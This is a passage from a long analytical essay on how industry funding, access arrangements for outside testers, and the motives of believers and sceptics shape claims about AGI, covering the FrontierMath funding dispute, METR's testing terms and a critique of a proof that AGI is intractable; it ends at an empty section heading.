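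Study design also leaves room for influence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers used a lenient statistical threshold to measure Facebook's benefits for well-being. Meta collaborated on studies of possible harm in the 2020 election, and these used a much stricter threshold. Each choice is defensible, but a finding about votes for Donald Trump that failed the strict test would have passed the lenient one. AI testing allows similar freedom, as Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 show.

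### How common the ties are

The largest count of industry ties covers research on language processing, the field behind today's language models. For *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) collected 58,687 papers from the field's main archive. They used words in the authors' affiliations to identify companies ("GmbH", "Corporation" or a brand such as OpenAI) and academic institutions ("University"). They counted a paper as having a conflict of interest if at least one author gave a company affiliation.

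By that measure, 27.65% of the papers had an industry tie. The often quoted figure of one in three applies only to recent years. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Papers written only by company staff made up less than 3% of the total, so about nine in ten of the tied papers were collaborations with academics.

This way of counting includes some harmless cases, such as a Google engineer's paper on Finnish grammar, and misses some serious ones, such as a paper by a professor whose laboratory runs entirely on Google's money, if she and her co-authors list only their universities. Bosten and Kleinberg did not measure whether ties harmed the findings. They say that the consequences are "yet to be determined" and that a conflict is not necessarily a problem. Their concern comes from other fields, such as nutrition, where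 one review found studies paid for entirely by industry about seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. They propose that the field's conferences require authors to declare their conflicts, as many journals already do.

Research on social media, a related field, gives some idea of how well such declarations work. Its papers are not about AGI, but its researchers also depend on technology companies for data and access, including some of the same companies. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or published with their staff. They counted only ties that fell within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

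About half the papers (49%) had an industry tie, but only 20% showed any link to industry in the text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had an industry tie. The true figures are probably higher, because when the team checked the CVs of academics who had edited some of the papers, it found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which those academics had company funding.

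Of the 1,210 authors, 21% had industry ties, and 10% accounted for 79% of the total, measured in years of company support. Researchers with these ties also judge other people's work. Editors with recent ties handled about a third of the papers that had academic editors, and none of the published papers mentioned those ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only one paper in five had no industry ties among its authors, editors or reviewers. That estimate is less certain than the other figures because it relies on 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named.

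The study also found that industry ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. Companies may have preferred to fund studies of their users' faults, or researchers who already liked that subject may have attracted the money. Any bias in AI research could well run in a different direction, because a social media company wants outsiders to overlook harm, whereas an AI company that is raising money may want to impress them.

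### Who owned the mathematics test

FrontierMath, the mathematics test on which Astra scored so well, shows how an industry tie can affect the evidence on AI's abilities. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, created the test and, after approaching several possible funders, agreed that OpenAI would pay for the work. Epoch announced the test in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. It had asked for permission to name its sponsor but had not yet received it.

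The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed non-disclosure agreements and were not allowed to discuss the problems by email. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, most people took this secrecy to mean that no AI company would see the problems.

On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had solved just over 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The same day, a new version of Epoch's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, which the four earlier versions had not mentioned. Neither OpenAI nor Epoch explained that OpenAI had most of the problems and their solutions. This became public in January 2025, after the complaint on LessWrong that contributors had not been told.

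Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing who paid, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and that Epoch needed its permission to disclose this publicly, but that nothing had stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if the contract barred Epoch only from naming OpenAI.

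Epoch's main safeguard was a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Besiroglu's reply implied that this set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician said that it was still in development and that Epoch could not yet vouch for o3's score. The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the safeguard was inadequate because OpenAI would still see the questions. He thought a fair test would use problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen.

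A company can benefit from owning a test even if it never trains on the answers, because it can run the test as often as it likes and keep whichever version of its model does best. If it tries 20 equally good versions on 300 problems, each version with a true success rate of 25%, the best score will average nearly 30% through luck alone. That advantage is unfair to competitors, but far too small to raise a score from 2% to 25%. Using the test to guide months of research could raise scores further, and outsiders couldn't see it happening.

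Later results give some reassurance. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a later OpenAI model solved 52% of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions it lacked. The gap was not statistically significant, but with only 53 problems in the second group, the comparison could have missed a real advantage of 20 points. The hardest tier provides a better answer to Romer, because OpenAI had never seen 20 of its 48 problems. The model solved 55% of those, compared with 25% of the problems that OpenAI had. Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of that tier, which corresponds to solving 40 of its 41 private problems, so access to some of them can hardly explain the score.

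In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in the scores of OpenAI's models. It promised to own its future benchmarks, offer all companies access on equal terms and name the funders at release. As promised, it owns the set of unsolved problems it released in July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, anyone can buy the programs that check the answers, though OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the original benchmark.

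That page also reports a June 2026 correction of errors affecting 42% of the problems. Faulty answer keys had probably made everybody's scores too low, and fixing them took a year and a half. The argument over funding had instead drawn attention to whether OpenAI's scores were too high.

### Testing a model that belongs to someone else

When a company claims that an unreleased model can do most people's jobs, outsiders can test the claim only if the company gives them access to the model. By contrast, anyone can check a published proof, such as OpenAI's for the Navier–Stokes problem, without seeing the model that wrote it.

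AI companies once gave outside testers access on very restrictive terms. METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, tried out early versions of GPT-4 and Claude before their release in 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that non-disclosure agreements covered all of this work and that METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms the company offered outside testers as of November 2025. Testers still sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI must approve what they publish, which it says is to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. The company offers to pay testers regardless of their results, and some decline. The terms are looser once a model is public. Testers of GPT-5 could publish findings from their own independent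 tests of the released version without OpenAI's approval, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies could remove confidential details about themselves but could not veto the report. However, they could leave the project at any point without METR disclosing it, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked what METR was finding.

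METR says with unusual frankness that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the project's design and how hard it resisted deletions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Many careful researchers would leave out such claims anyway, but they might not apply the same standard to flattering ones.

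Money is a smaller problem in METR's case, since it is funded by donations and takes no payment for these assessments, though it accepts free access to the models and free use of them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports up to September 2026, and the developer was a partner in 12 of them. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download, so the developers cannot withdraw access. METR says it also tests other companies' models independently after release, but this list includes no such tests.

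Even a willing company may give evaluators little time. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, found that METR had three weeks to evaluate GPT-5 in 2025, and that SecureBio, which studies biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A team with eight days can run tests it has already prepared but will struggle to follow up a surprising result.

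Technology may remove one way in which outside testers depend on AI companies. Testers normally send their questions through the company's own systems, where the company could read them and prepare for the next test. In August 2026 the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see, while Google's secrets stayed hidden from the testers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the method relies partly on hardware that can prove which software it is running, and that testers must still trust Google at some points. Such a system would let the owner of a benchmark like FrontierMath keep it secret from every developer, though it wouldn't oblige any developer to take the test.

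### Whether the goal itself narrows the questions

Industry ties may affect how researchers check a claim. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that making AGI the field's main goal also affects which claims anyone thinks to check. Because "AGI" has no agreed meaning, researchers can present almost any impressive result as progress, and nobody has said in advance what would count as failure.

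The idea of a "goal lottery" is that a field may adopt a goal because of incentives, available equipment or luck, without good scientific or social reasons. High benchmark scores bring money and reputation, so researchers pursue them even when the benchmark says little about real use. Efforts to build AGI also need enormous computing power, which gives the companies that own it an advantage in setting everyone else's agenda. Too little attention then goes to whether a particular tool works for the people who have to use it.

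The best reply to objections to AGI as a goal is that the field can keep the goal but needs better definitions of it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss a 2023 proposal to grade systems by levels, much as engineers grade self-driving cars, and concede that they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids their objections. But they think the term is now so hyped that careful definitions won't fix it, and that a single goal leaves too little room for others.

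The reply seems right about checking claims. Critics can, for instance, check Astra's scores against the forecasting panel's definition. The reply is less convincing about the choice of questions, since even a perfect definition of AGI would keep drawing people and computers towards AGI. It is unknown how much other research this has displaced, because the paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't try to measure it. One of the paper's examples also complicates the case against industry. Researchers neglected deep learning for decades, partly because gatekeepers favoured other approaches, so a field can overlook important questions even when no AGI companies are distracting it.

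### The case for keeping ties

Two of that paper's sixteen authors worked at Google, so it would count as having a conflict of interest under Bosten and Kleinberg's rule. Yet it argues against a goal that Google's AI laboratory pursues, which means an industry tie evidently doesn't prevent criticism.

Company researchers also know things that outsiders can't easily find out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, severe critics of industry influence, accept that companies are often best placed to discover harm in their own products because they have the data and see the problems first. The public learned about Meta's research on Instagram and teenagers' mental health from documents leaked by an employee, Frances Haugen. In the FrontierMath case, a contractor working for Epoch made the complaint that brought out the details.

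Many of the companies' best-known critics used to work for them, including Kokotajlo, Coxon and Timnit Gebru. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say Google fired Gebru after she refused to retract work on the problems of large language models. She later co-wrote a paper arguing that some conceptions of AGI break a basic rule of engineering, because nobody can test a system under normal operating conditions if it is supposed to work in any conditions. Her career supports both sides of the argument about ties, because Google employed a researcher who understood its models well enough to criticise them but, by Bak-Coleman and colleagues' account, fired her after she did.

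Excluding every reviewer with an industry tie would also leave journals without most of the field's prominent researchers. In the social media study, authors with six or more papers in the leading journals almost always had such a tie. Disclosure lets journals keep these reviewers and lets readers decide how much allowance to make for their ties.

Readers can still only guess how much to discount claims about AGI because of industry ties. Neither study of ties compared the views of researchers with and without them on whether AGI is possible, which methods could produce it or when it might arrive. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest tracking authors before and after they join a company. Their data would allow this, though few papers on language processing include a forecast of AGI. OpenAI's terms for GPT-5 would allow a smaller test sooner. Testers needed the company's approval to publish what they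 found before release, but the same testers could publish freely on the released model. If their independent reports were consistently less flattering than the approved ones, after allowing for changes to the model, the approval requirement would be the likely reason.

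## Motives for dismissing AGI

People who doubt that AGI is achievable can have bad motives too. Their doubt has been attributed to fear, wounded pride, bad memories of earlier hype, and an interest in selling books or escaping regulation. But most writing on sceptics' motives is about people who doubt that AI is dangerous, and someone can doubt that while expecting AGI next year.

### Dread and self-worth

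In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing gave an early account of how fear could lead people to deny that machines can think. Among the objections he expected was one he called "heads in the sand", that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope machines can't do it. He wrote that few people would put it so openly, but that it affected most who thought about the question. He expected it to be especially strong among intellectuals, because they value thinking more highly than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't try to refute the objection and suggested that "consolation would be more appropriate".

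If Turing was right, people who dread AGI should think it less likely than equally informed people who don't. In at least one survey, the pattern was the reverse. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) asked researchers in language processing whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and whether recent work was a significant step towards AGI. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the other. This doesn't show that sceptics are free of the bias, because thinking AGI is possible also makes people more likely to dread it.

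In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist who works on AI safety, quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum, who suggests that superintelligence threatens people's sense of self-worth and that people who feel secure in their self-worth are more receptive to threatening information. To test whether this threat is a cause of scepticism, researchers could ask half of a group of sceptics to write about something they are proud of, show the whole group the same evidence about AI, and see whether those who did the writing changed their minds more. Yampolskiy reports no such experiment.

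There is better evidence that existing beliefs affect how people judge AI's work. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), participants who thought AI incapable of thinking tended to overrate the logic of human-written texts. Those who thought it capable overrated AI's reasoning and were more willing to criticise the human arguments. The result doesn't show that dread contributed to either bias.

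### Raising the bar

When a machine masters a skill that people considered a sign of intelligence, they often decide that the skill never was one. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) discusses this "AI effect" and argues that Turing expected it from experts. He had noticed that people see little intelligence in behaviour they can explain and predict, so he wanted people who were not experts on machines to judge his test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. In his 1950 paper, he complained that people who hear how a machine might do something clever think the method is "really rather base".

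According to *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025), calculation was a prominent part of intelligence tests in the 1930s, and psychologists gave it less weight after calculating machines spread. They need not have been defending human pride, since skill at arithmetic is less useful to someone who owns a calculator. Eden (2016) writes in *The Singularity Controversy*, a think-tank report, that the standard for AI can also rise without anyone intending it, because textbooks define AI by the problems that seem difficult but solvable when the books are written, so each success changes the definition.

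*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports a direct test of the AI effect by Benoît Monin of Stanford and his doctoral student Erik Santoro. They listed twenty human attributes, ten that AI shares, such as using logic and language, and ten that they considered distinctive to people, such as having a sense of humour and feeling love. About 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential.

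Participants in Monin and Santoro's experiment did not rate logic and the other attributes that humans share with AI as less essential to being human. Monin and Santoro had predicted that they would, and the usual accusation against sceptics depends on their doing so. The experiment also asked about being human, not about AGI, and a person can think love is essential to being human without thinking AGI needs it.

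Sceptics reply that some tests turned out to be too easy. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) allows that people may be changing the definition to keep machines out, or may be learning what intelligence is. Chess is a good example of such learning. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could do almost nothing else, which showed that winning at chess doesn't require general intelligence.

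A fair revision should follow from a definition that the critic gave before the machine succeeded. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, does well by this standard. In 2019 he defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and although OpenAI's o3 partly beat his first set of puzzles in 2024, the later versions still test how well a system copes with something new. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the designers keep substantial control over the tasks and their revision, and that a strict definition is as much a choice as a loose one. Huang does worse than Chollet because he dropped his billion-dollar test without replacing it.

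It also helps to ask whether people would pass the new test. Turing's list of things that people said machines would never do included "make mistakes". Critics now cite language models' mistakes as evidence that they aren't intelligent, which is reasonable only if competent people don't make the same kinds of mistakes.

### Ridicule, funding and professional standing

AI researchers have also had practical reasons to sound doubtful. After earlier promises failed, many stopped calling their work "artificial intelligence". *Man and Machine* (2013) quotes a 2005 New York Times article that said they feared looking like "wild-eyed dreamers", and notes that some preferred labels such as "informatics" or "cognitive systems". *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), a dissertation based on interviews with researchers, links their dislike of hype to fear of another AI winter,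 though its sample was small and unrepresentative.

Yampolskiy reports that when he and a colleague wrote about how somebody might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted them with concerns about how the paper might affect the field's development and funding. He calls this kind of objection "Keep it Quiet". This is only his side of the story, and it shows that the researchers feared bad publicity, not that they privately expected AGI.

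A simple calculation shows how fear of ridicule could make people sound more doubtful than they are. Suppose that wrongly predicting AGI by some date costs a researcher F in reputation, and wrongly dismissing it costs M. If the researcher gives AGI a probability p, predicting it costs (1 − p) × F on average and dismissing it costs p × M. Predicting it is the safer choice only if

p > F / (F + M)

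If wrongly predicting AGI harms a researcher's reputation three times as much as wrongly dismissing it, predicting it is the safer choice only for those who think it more than 75% likely. A researcher who thinks it 70% likely will still dismiss it in public. If wrongly dismissing AGI is three times as harmful instead, the threshold falls to 25%, and some researchers who think AGI unlikely will predict it. Concern for reputation can therefore lead researchers to exaggerate their doubt in 2005 and their belief in 2026.

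The 2022 survey allows a rough check on whether researchers were hiding a belief in AGI, because it asked for their own views and for a guess at how many colleagues agreed. Of those who took a side, 57% thought recent work was a significant step towards AGI, and the guesses were similarly split. If many had been hiding their belief, the guesses should have been too low. Respondents were most wrong about how many colleagues thought bigger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in language processing. They guessed 47%, but the figure was 17%, so they underestimated how common doubt about scaling was. The survey predates ChatGPT, however, and 73% of respondents were academics, so it can't show what researchers in companies say or hide today.

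Caution after past failures can also be rational. Turing compared it to a burnt child's fear of fire and called both "scientific induction", or generalising from experience. He warned that the experience may be too narrow. People in 1950 had seen thousands of machines, each useful for one limited purpose, and concluded that all machines must be like that, although many of the limits came from having very little storage. Past failures are a good reason to doubt today's systems if they share the weaknesses that caused those failures. Even Yampolskiy, a severe critic of sceptics, says that early doubters improved AI research by making its predictions more conservative.

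Some researchers may also be defending their discipline. In the survey, half of respondents thought that solving some important problems in language processing would require explicit representations of grammar or meaning based on linguistic theory. And 61% expected at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 to take clear inspiration from the past fifty years of linguistics or cognitive science. These answers were surprising because the leading systems of the time used almost nothing from either field.

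Linguists lose standing if a bigger model makes linguistics unnecessary. To show that this affects their judgement, a study would have to find that they doubt such a model is possible more often than colleagues who know the same evidence. The survey recorded each person's subfields, so its data might allow a comparison, but any difference could also arise because linguists know more about what language requires.

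*Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024), a paper by critics of such claims, admits that academic researchers are not free from biases and interests, and urges them to protect their "academic legitimacy". It asks that claims of human-like intelligence face severe tests, which a false claim would probably fail. This is good advice whatever the motive for giving it. People who warn about AI also have a discipline to defend. Yampolskiy wants less weight given to AI researchers who don't specialise in safety, comparing them to cement experts who are asked where to put the emergency exits. Following his advice would give his own specialism more influence.

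### Selling doubt

Some people make their living as skeptics. Yampolskiy calls them "professional skeptics" and includes Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society and publisher of *Skeptic* magazine. If readers' tastes influence what these writers say, the writers should express more doubt as their skeptical audience grows, or leave out evidence that would disappoint it. Comparing a critic's articles with subscription figures could test this, but Yampolskiy doesn't attempt it.

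Yann LeCun has a much larger commercial stake, a $3 billion AI company that stands to gain if investors come to share his doubts about GPT-style language models. He publicly doubted that AGI was near before the company existed, so it can't have caused those doubts, though it could make him slower to change his mind. His argument that errors multiply as a model's output gets longer doesn't depend on what he owns, and engineers can test it by measuring how often models fail as tasks get longer.

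James O'Sullivan, the university lecturer who wrote *The Politics Of Superintelligence* for Noema, has no obvious commercial stake. He argues that people deliberately use stories about superintelligence for political ends, and that governments in several countries now concentrate on speculative future systems. Even if he is right, superintelligence could still be feasible. LeCun's argument is more useful for judging feasibility, even though he has a financial stake.

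Sceptics can fairly reply that far less money depends on doubting AGI than on believing in it. Anthropic and OpenAI together are worth about $2.75 trillion, more than 900 times as much as LeCun's company. His company is also trying to build very capable AI, but by a different method, so it needs investors to doubt only their method. Money therefore probably pushes the public debate as a whole towards belief. It may still affect individual sceptics, because a writer who lives on subscriptions from people who dislike AI could find it as hard to change sides as an engineer with shares in an AI company.

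### Developers who deny danger

According to Yampolskiy, AI developers whose pay, shares and reputation depend on unobstructed development find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe, because admitting it could lead to costly precautions, a moratorium or a ban. He also blames optimism bias, which makes people think they are less at risk than others, and confirmation bias, which makes them interpret new information as support for what they already believe. Confirmation bias should affect people who believe AGI is achievable just as much.

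Yampolskiy's evidence for the financial motive is an analogy to tobacco companies, which assured the public that cigarettes were safe, and oil companies, which rejected the link between fossil fuels and climate change "despite knowing better". To show that AI developers behave similarly, he would need private statements admitting a danger that the same people deny in public, or an example of a company that tells investors AGI is close but tells legislators it is far away. He offers neither. The analogy also fits the leading companies badly now that several of their chief executives warn of catastrophe.

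The most profitable claim for a developer is usually that AGI is near and safe, so a developer who wants to deny that AGI is dangerous usually has no reason to deny that it is achievable. A developer has reason to deny both only when it wants to avoid regulation, because rules for a technology that is a century away look premature.

Yampolskiy sorts objections to AI risk into six groups. One, which he calls "biased", includes "Keep it Quiet" and Turing's "heads in the sand". He puts the main objections about feasibility in other groups and answers them as arguments. To the objection that current methods may not lead to AGI, he replies that this "may be true" and that safety researchers need all the time they can get.

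In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), a longer survey of the same subject, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are less careful. They sort sceptics' arguments by the "mistaken thinking" behind them, which assumes that the thinking is mistaken. They promise to reveal the critics' motivations implicitly, but later concede that they cannot "in good faith" say whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive. In the earlier paper, Yampolskiy acknowledged that he too would benefit if AI safety flourished. He suggested that juries of scientists from outside the field should judge the evidence, which would reduce the influence of interests like his and developers'.

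### Whether critics refused to debate

Eden complains more broadly that critics tried to "delegitimise" the debate about AI instead of answering the arguments. His examples include critics who mocked the subject as the "Rapture of the Nerds" and an American think tank that called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking luddites. He also objects that critics attack the plot of *The Terminator*, although nearly all serious writers on superintelligence reject the idea of a malicious robot uprising. Like Yampolskiy, Eden writes mainly about risk and has a position to defend, since he belongs to a think tank that studies the disruptive effects of computing.

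Somebody could test the complaint by comparing how often a sample of critical articles and a sample of articles by people who take AGI seriously address a published argument. Eden gives examples but no count, and his own career provides some counterexamples. A book he co-edited in 2013, for instance, printed a critic's rebuttal after each essay. He also reports that nobody in the conference sessions he organised argued for ignoring AI's risks, but people who think the subject is nonsense seldom attend conferences about it.

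People who warn about AI can also try to disqualify their opponents. Yampolskiy likens AI risk sceptics to people who deny climate change, and writes that a "sharp mind" could hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. This implies that anyone still unconvinced is slow or badly read, whatever their objection.

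## Why few claims about AGI are checked closely

Critics who leave an argument about AGI unanswered may be avoiding it, as Eden suspects, or they may not have had time to read it. In a 1971 essay on how organisations handle information, the social scientist Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because information uses up its recipients' attention. Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015) reprints his comparison with rabbits, which make lettuce scarce as they multiply.

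Simon also pointed out that the people who receive information bear most of its cost. He told his friends to work out what the New York Times cost them, including the time they spent reading it. His defence against fast talkers was to wait. We can't think fast enough to refute them, he said, so we listen patiently and find the hole in the argument the next day. This works well against a single salesman, but anyone following the AGI debate has new arguments to deal with by then.

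Faster machines don't help if they only produce more to read. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) includes an extract in which Simon describes a Foreign Office whose teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The office replaced them with much faster printers, and apparently nobody asked whether the officials could read the extra messages. Martin Shubik, who spoke on the same panel, added that it is easy to swindle unwary shareholders by giving them financial details and footnotes they don't understand.

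### A limit on how much people can check

Suppose that N claims about AGI appear in a year, that each takes k hours to check, and that qualified people have B hours a year for checking. They can check at most B/k claims, so the share they check has an upper limit:

share checked ≤ B / (N × k)

As an invented example, if 40 qualified people each spare 100 hours a year, B is 4,000. If 2,000 claims appear and each takes 10 hours to check, the limit is 4,000/20,000, or 20%. If language models then made plausible arguments so easy to write that 10,000 claims appeared, the limit would fall to 4%. The number of unchecked claims would rise from at least 1,600 to at least 9,600, even if everyone were as diligent and honest as before. AI can help the checkers too, but if it only halved their time per claim, the limit would rise only to 8%. To get back to 20%, they would have to check each claim in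 two hours.

The true share is probably well below the limit, because checkers tend to choose the same famous claims. In the first example, they have time for 400 checks. If 200 of those go to the ten best-known claims, they cover only 210 different claims, about 10%. Some of that duplication is useful, since a second checker may catch what the first missed.

On the other hand, many claims are repeats. If 500 articles quote the same forecast by Jensen Huang, one good check covers them all, so N should be the number of distinct claims. But the check still has to reach the readers of those 500 articles.

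How closely claims about AGI are checked also depends on who counts as qualified to check them. Only testers whom the company lets in can check a claim about an unreleased model, and cuts in specialist reporting reduce the hours that journalists can spend checking AGI claims.

Qualified people also need a reason to spend time checking claims. Suppose a published refutation earns a researcher half as much credit per hour as original work, and confirming a sound claim earns none. If half the claims they check are flawed, checking earns them a quarter as much credit per hour as original work. Yet a public check can be very valuable to everyone else. If 1,000 readers would each need 10 hours to examine a claim, one person's 10 hours of checking could save them 10,000 hours in total, provided they hear about the result.

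### The argument that learning to think like a person is intractable

One sceptical claim shows how checking works. In September 2024, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues announced in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* a formal proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They accept that human thought may be a kind of computation, and so that AGI may be possible in principle, but they dispute the claim that machine learning will achieve it, whether by current or future methods.

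Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour. Each item pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. A string of n zeros and ones describes the situation, and another string describes the behaviour. Dr Ingenia can draw as many of these pairs as they like from a distribution called D, and can use any learning method. They must find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves roughly as people do:

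Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, A(s) is what the program does in it, and B_s is the set of things people might do in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, so the fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The program has to beat guessing by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as the length n of the situation grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With n at 100 and a power of 2, the margin is one in 10,000. If half of all behaviours would pass as human, the program needs to be right only 50.01% of the time. The learning method can sometimes fail, as long as its chance of success also doesn't shrink too fast.

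Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning, and according to their theorem, even this is intractable. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size, though small cases might still be easy. For example, if the time doubled with every extra digit of input, going from 100 digits to 200 would multiply the time by about 10^30.

The proof uses a reduction, which shows that a fast solution to one problem would also give a fast solution to another that mathematicians already believe to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw pairs consisting of a string x and a single digit y, and knows that either some short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara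 showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

Suppose somebody has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They give it the pairs from a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, treating each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour. They run the method many times, test each resulting program on fresh pairs and keep the best one. If it does noticeably better than chance, a perfect program must exist, because the puzzle rules out anything in between. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly no perfect program. This would solve an intractable problem quickly, a contradiction, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist. Like most results of this kind, the argument assumes that certain famous problems have no fast solution, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

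Van Rooij and colleagues wrote that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, and that today's systems are at best "decoys". They also argued that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. This argument makes their conclusion hard to test by experiment, because they can attribute any success to a lenient test.

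### From a theorem to "never"

In February 2024, before the paper appeared in a journal, the Dutch language and literature website Neerlandistiek (2024) reported on a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem. According to the report, learning a model of human cognition from examples was hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The abstract of the published paper omits this qualification, which makes the claim broader.

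Radboud University, where van Rooij works, then announced in a press release that AGI was "far from inevitable". This modest claim hardly needs a theorem, since a war or a ban could also prevent AGI. But the university also said the AI companies' predictions were unlikely ever to come true, whereas the paper's claim was about the next few decades.

By 2026 the claim had become stronger. Van Rooij and Guest published *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which warns psychologists about the traps of using AI in their research. In Radboud University's press release, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij cited their earlier research for the claim that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". She added that companies wouldn't get close even with astronomical resources.

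### The flaw in the proof

In November 2024, less than two months after van Rooij and colleagues published their proof, Guerzhoy pointed out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that it uses D in two different senses. D describes how people behave when the problem is introduced, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently, including the deliberately awkward ones in Perfect-vs-Chance puzzles. A method that learns human behaviour might be useless on those puzzles, in which case the contradiction does not arise.

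So the theorem rules out only a method that could learn everything, which computer scientists have long known to be impossible. A method that learns human behaviour may still be possible.

Guerzhoy also showed that the argument would rule out tasks computers can already do. Replacing "AGI" in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled pictures, leaves the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then show that learning to classify those pictures is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The same substitution would show that even a trivial task, such as telling dark images from bright ones, is intractable to learn.

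Van Rooij and colleagues might reply that human behaviour is varied enough to include the hard-to-learn cases. With pen and paper, people can in principle carry out any procedure a computer can, including ones designed to be impossible to work out from their results, such as the scrambling functions used in cryptography. Guerzhoy considered this reply and found it incomplete. Data on people's behaviour might include their working, which would make the procedure easier to learn, or might already contain a program for it. A repaired proof would have to show that the unlearnable parts of human behaviour matter, since few people would deny that a system was AGI just because it couldn't guess somebody's secret code.

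A repaired proof would also need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to account for learning methods that start with helpful assumptions. The network that performed well on ImageNet had a structure well suited to pictures, and some other structure might suit human behaviour equally well. The qualification about the class of models in the report of van Rooij's talk had allowed for this possibility.

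The objection seems to refute the claimed proof that AGI is intractable. Guerzhoy acknowledges that it doesn't show AGI is achievable. Learning human behaviour may still be too hard for reasons nobody has yet formalised.

Even a repaired proof would not rule out some kinds of AGI, because Dr Ingenia's task is to produce a system that imitates people. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system could do that while behaving in ways no person would, much as Deep Blue won at chess without playing like a human.

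A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), adds a more general reason for doubt. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures that use language. If producing them is intractable, then either computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard or something extremely improbable happened here. This is suggestive, but evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, so the task could be possible and still far beyond any company's budget.

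### Who noticed

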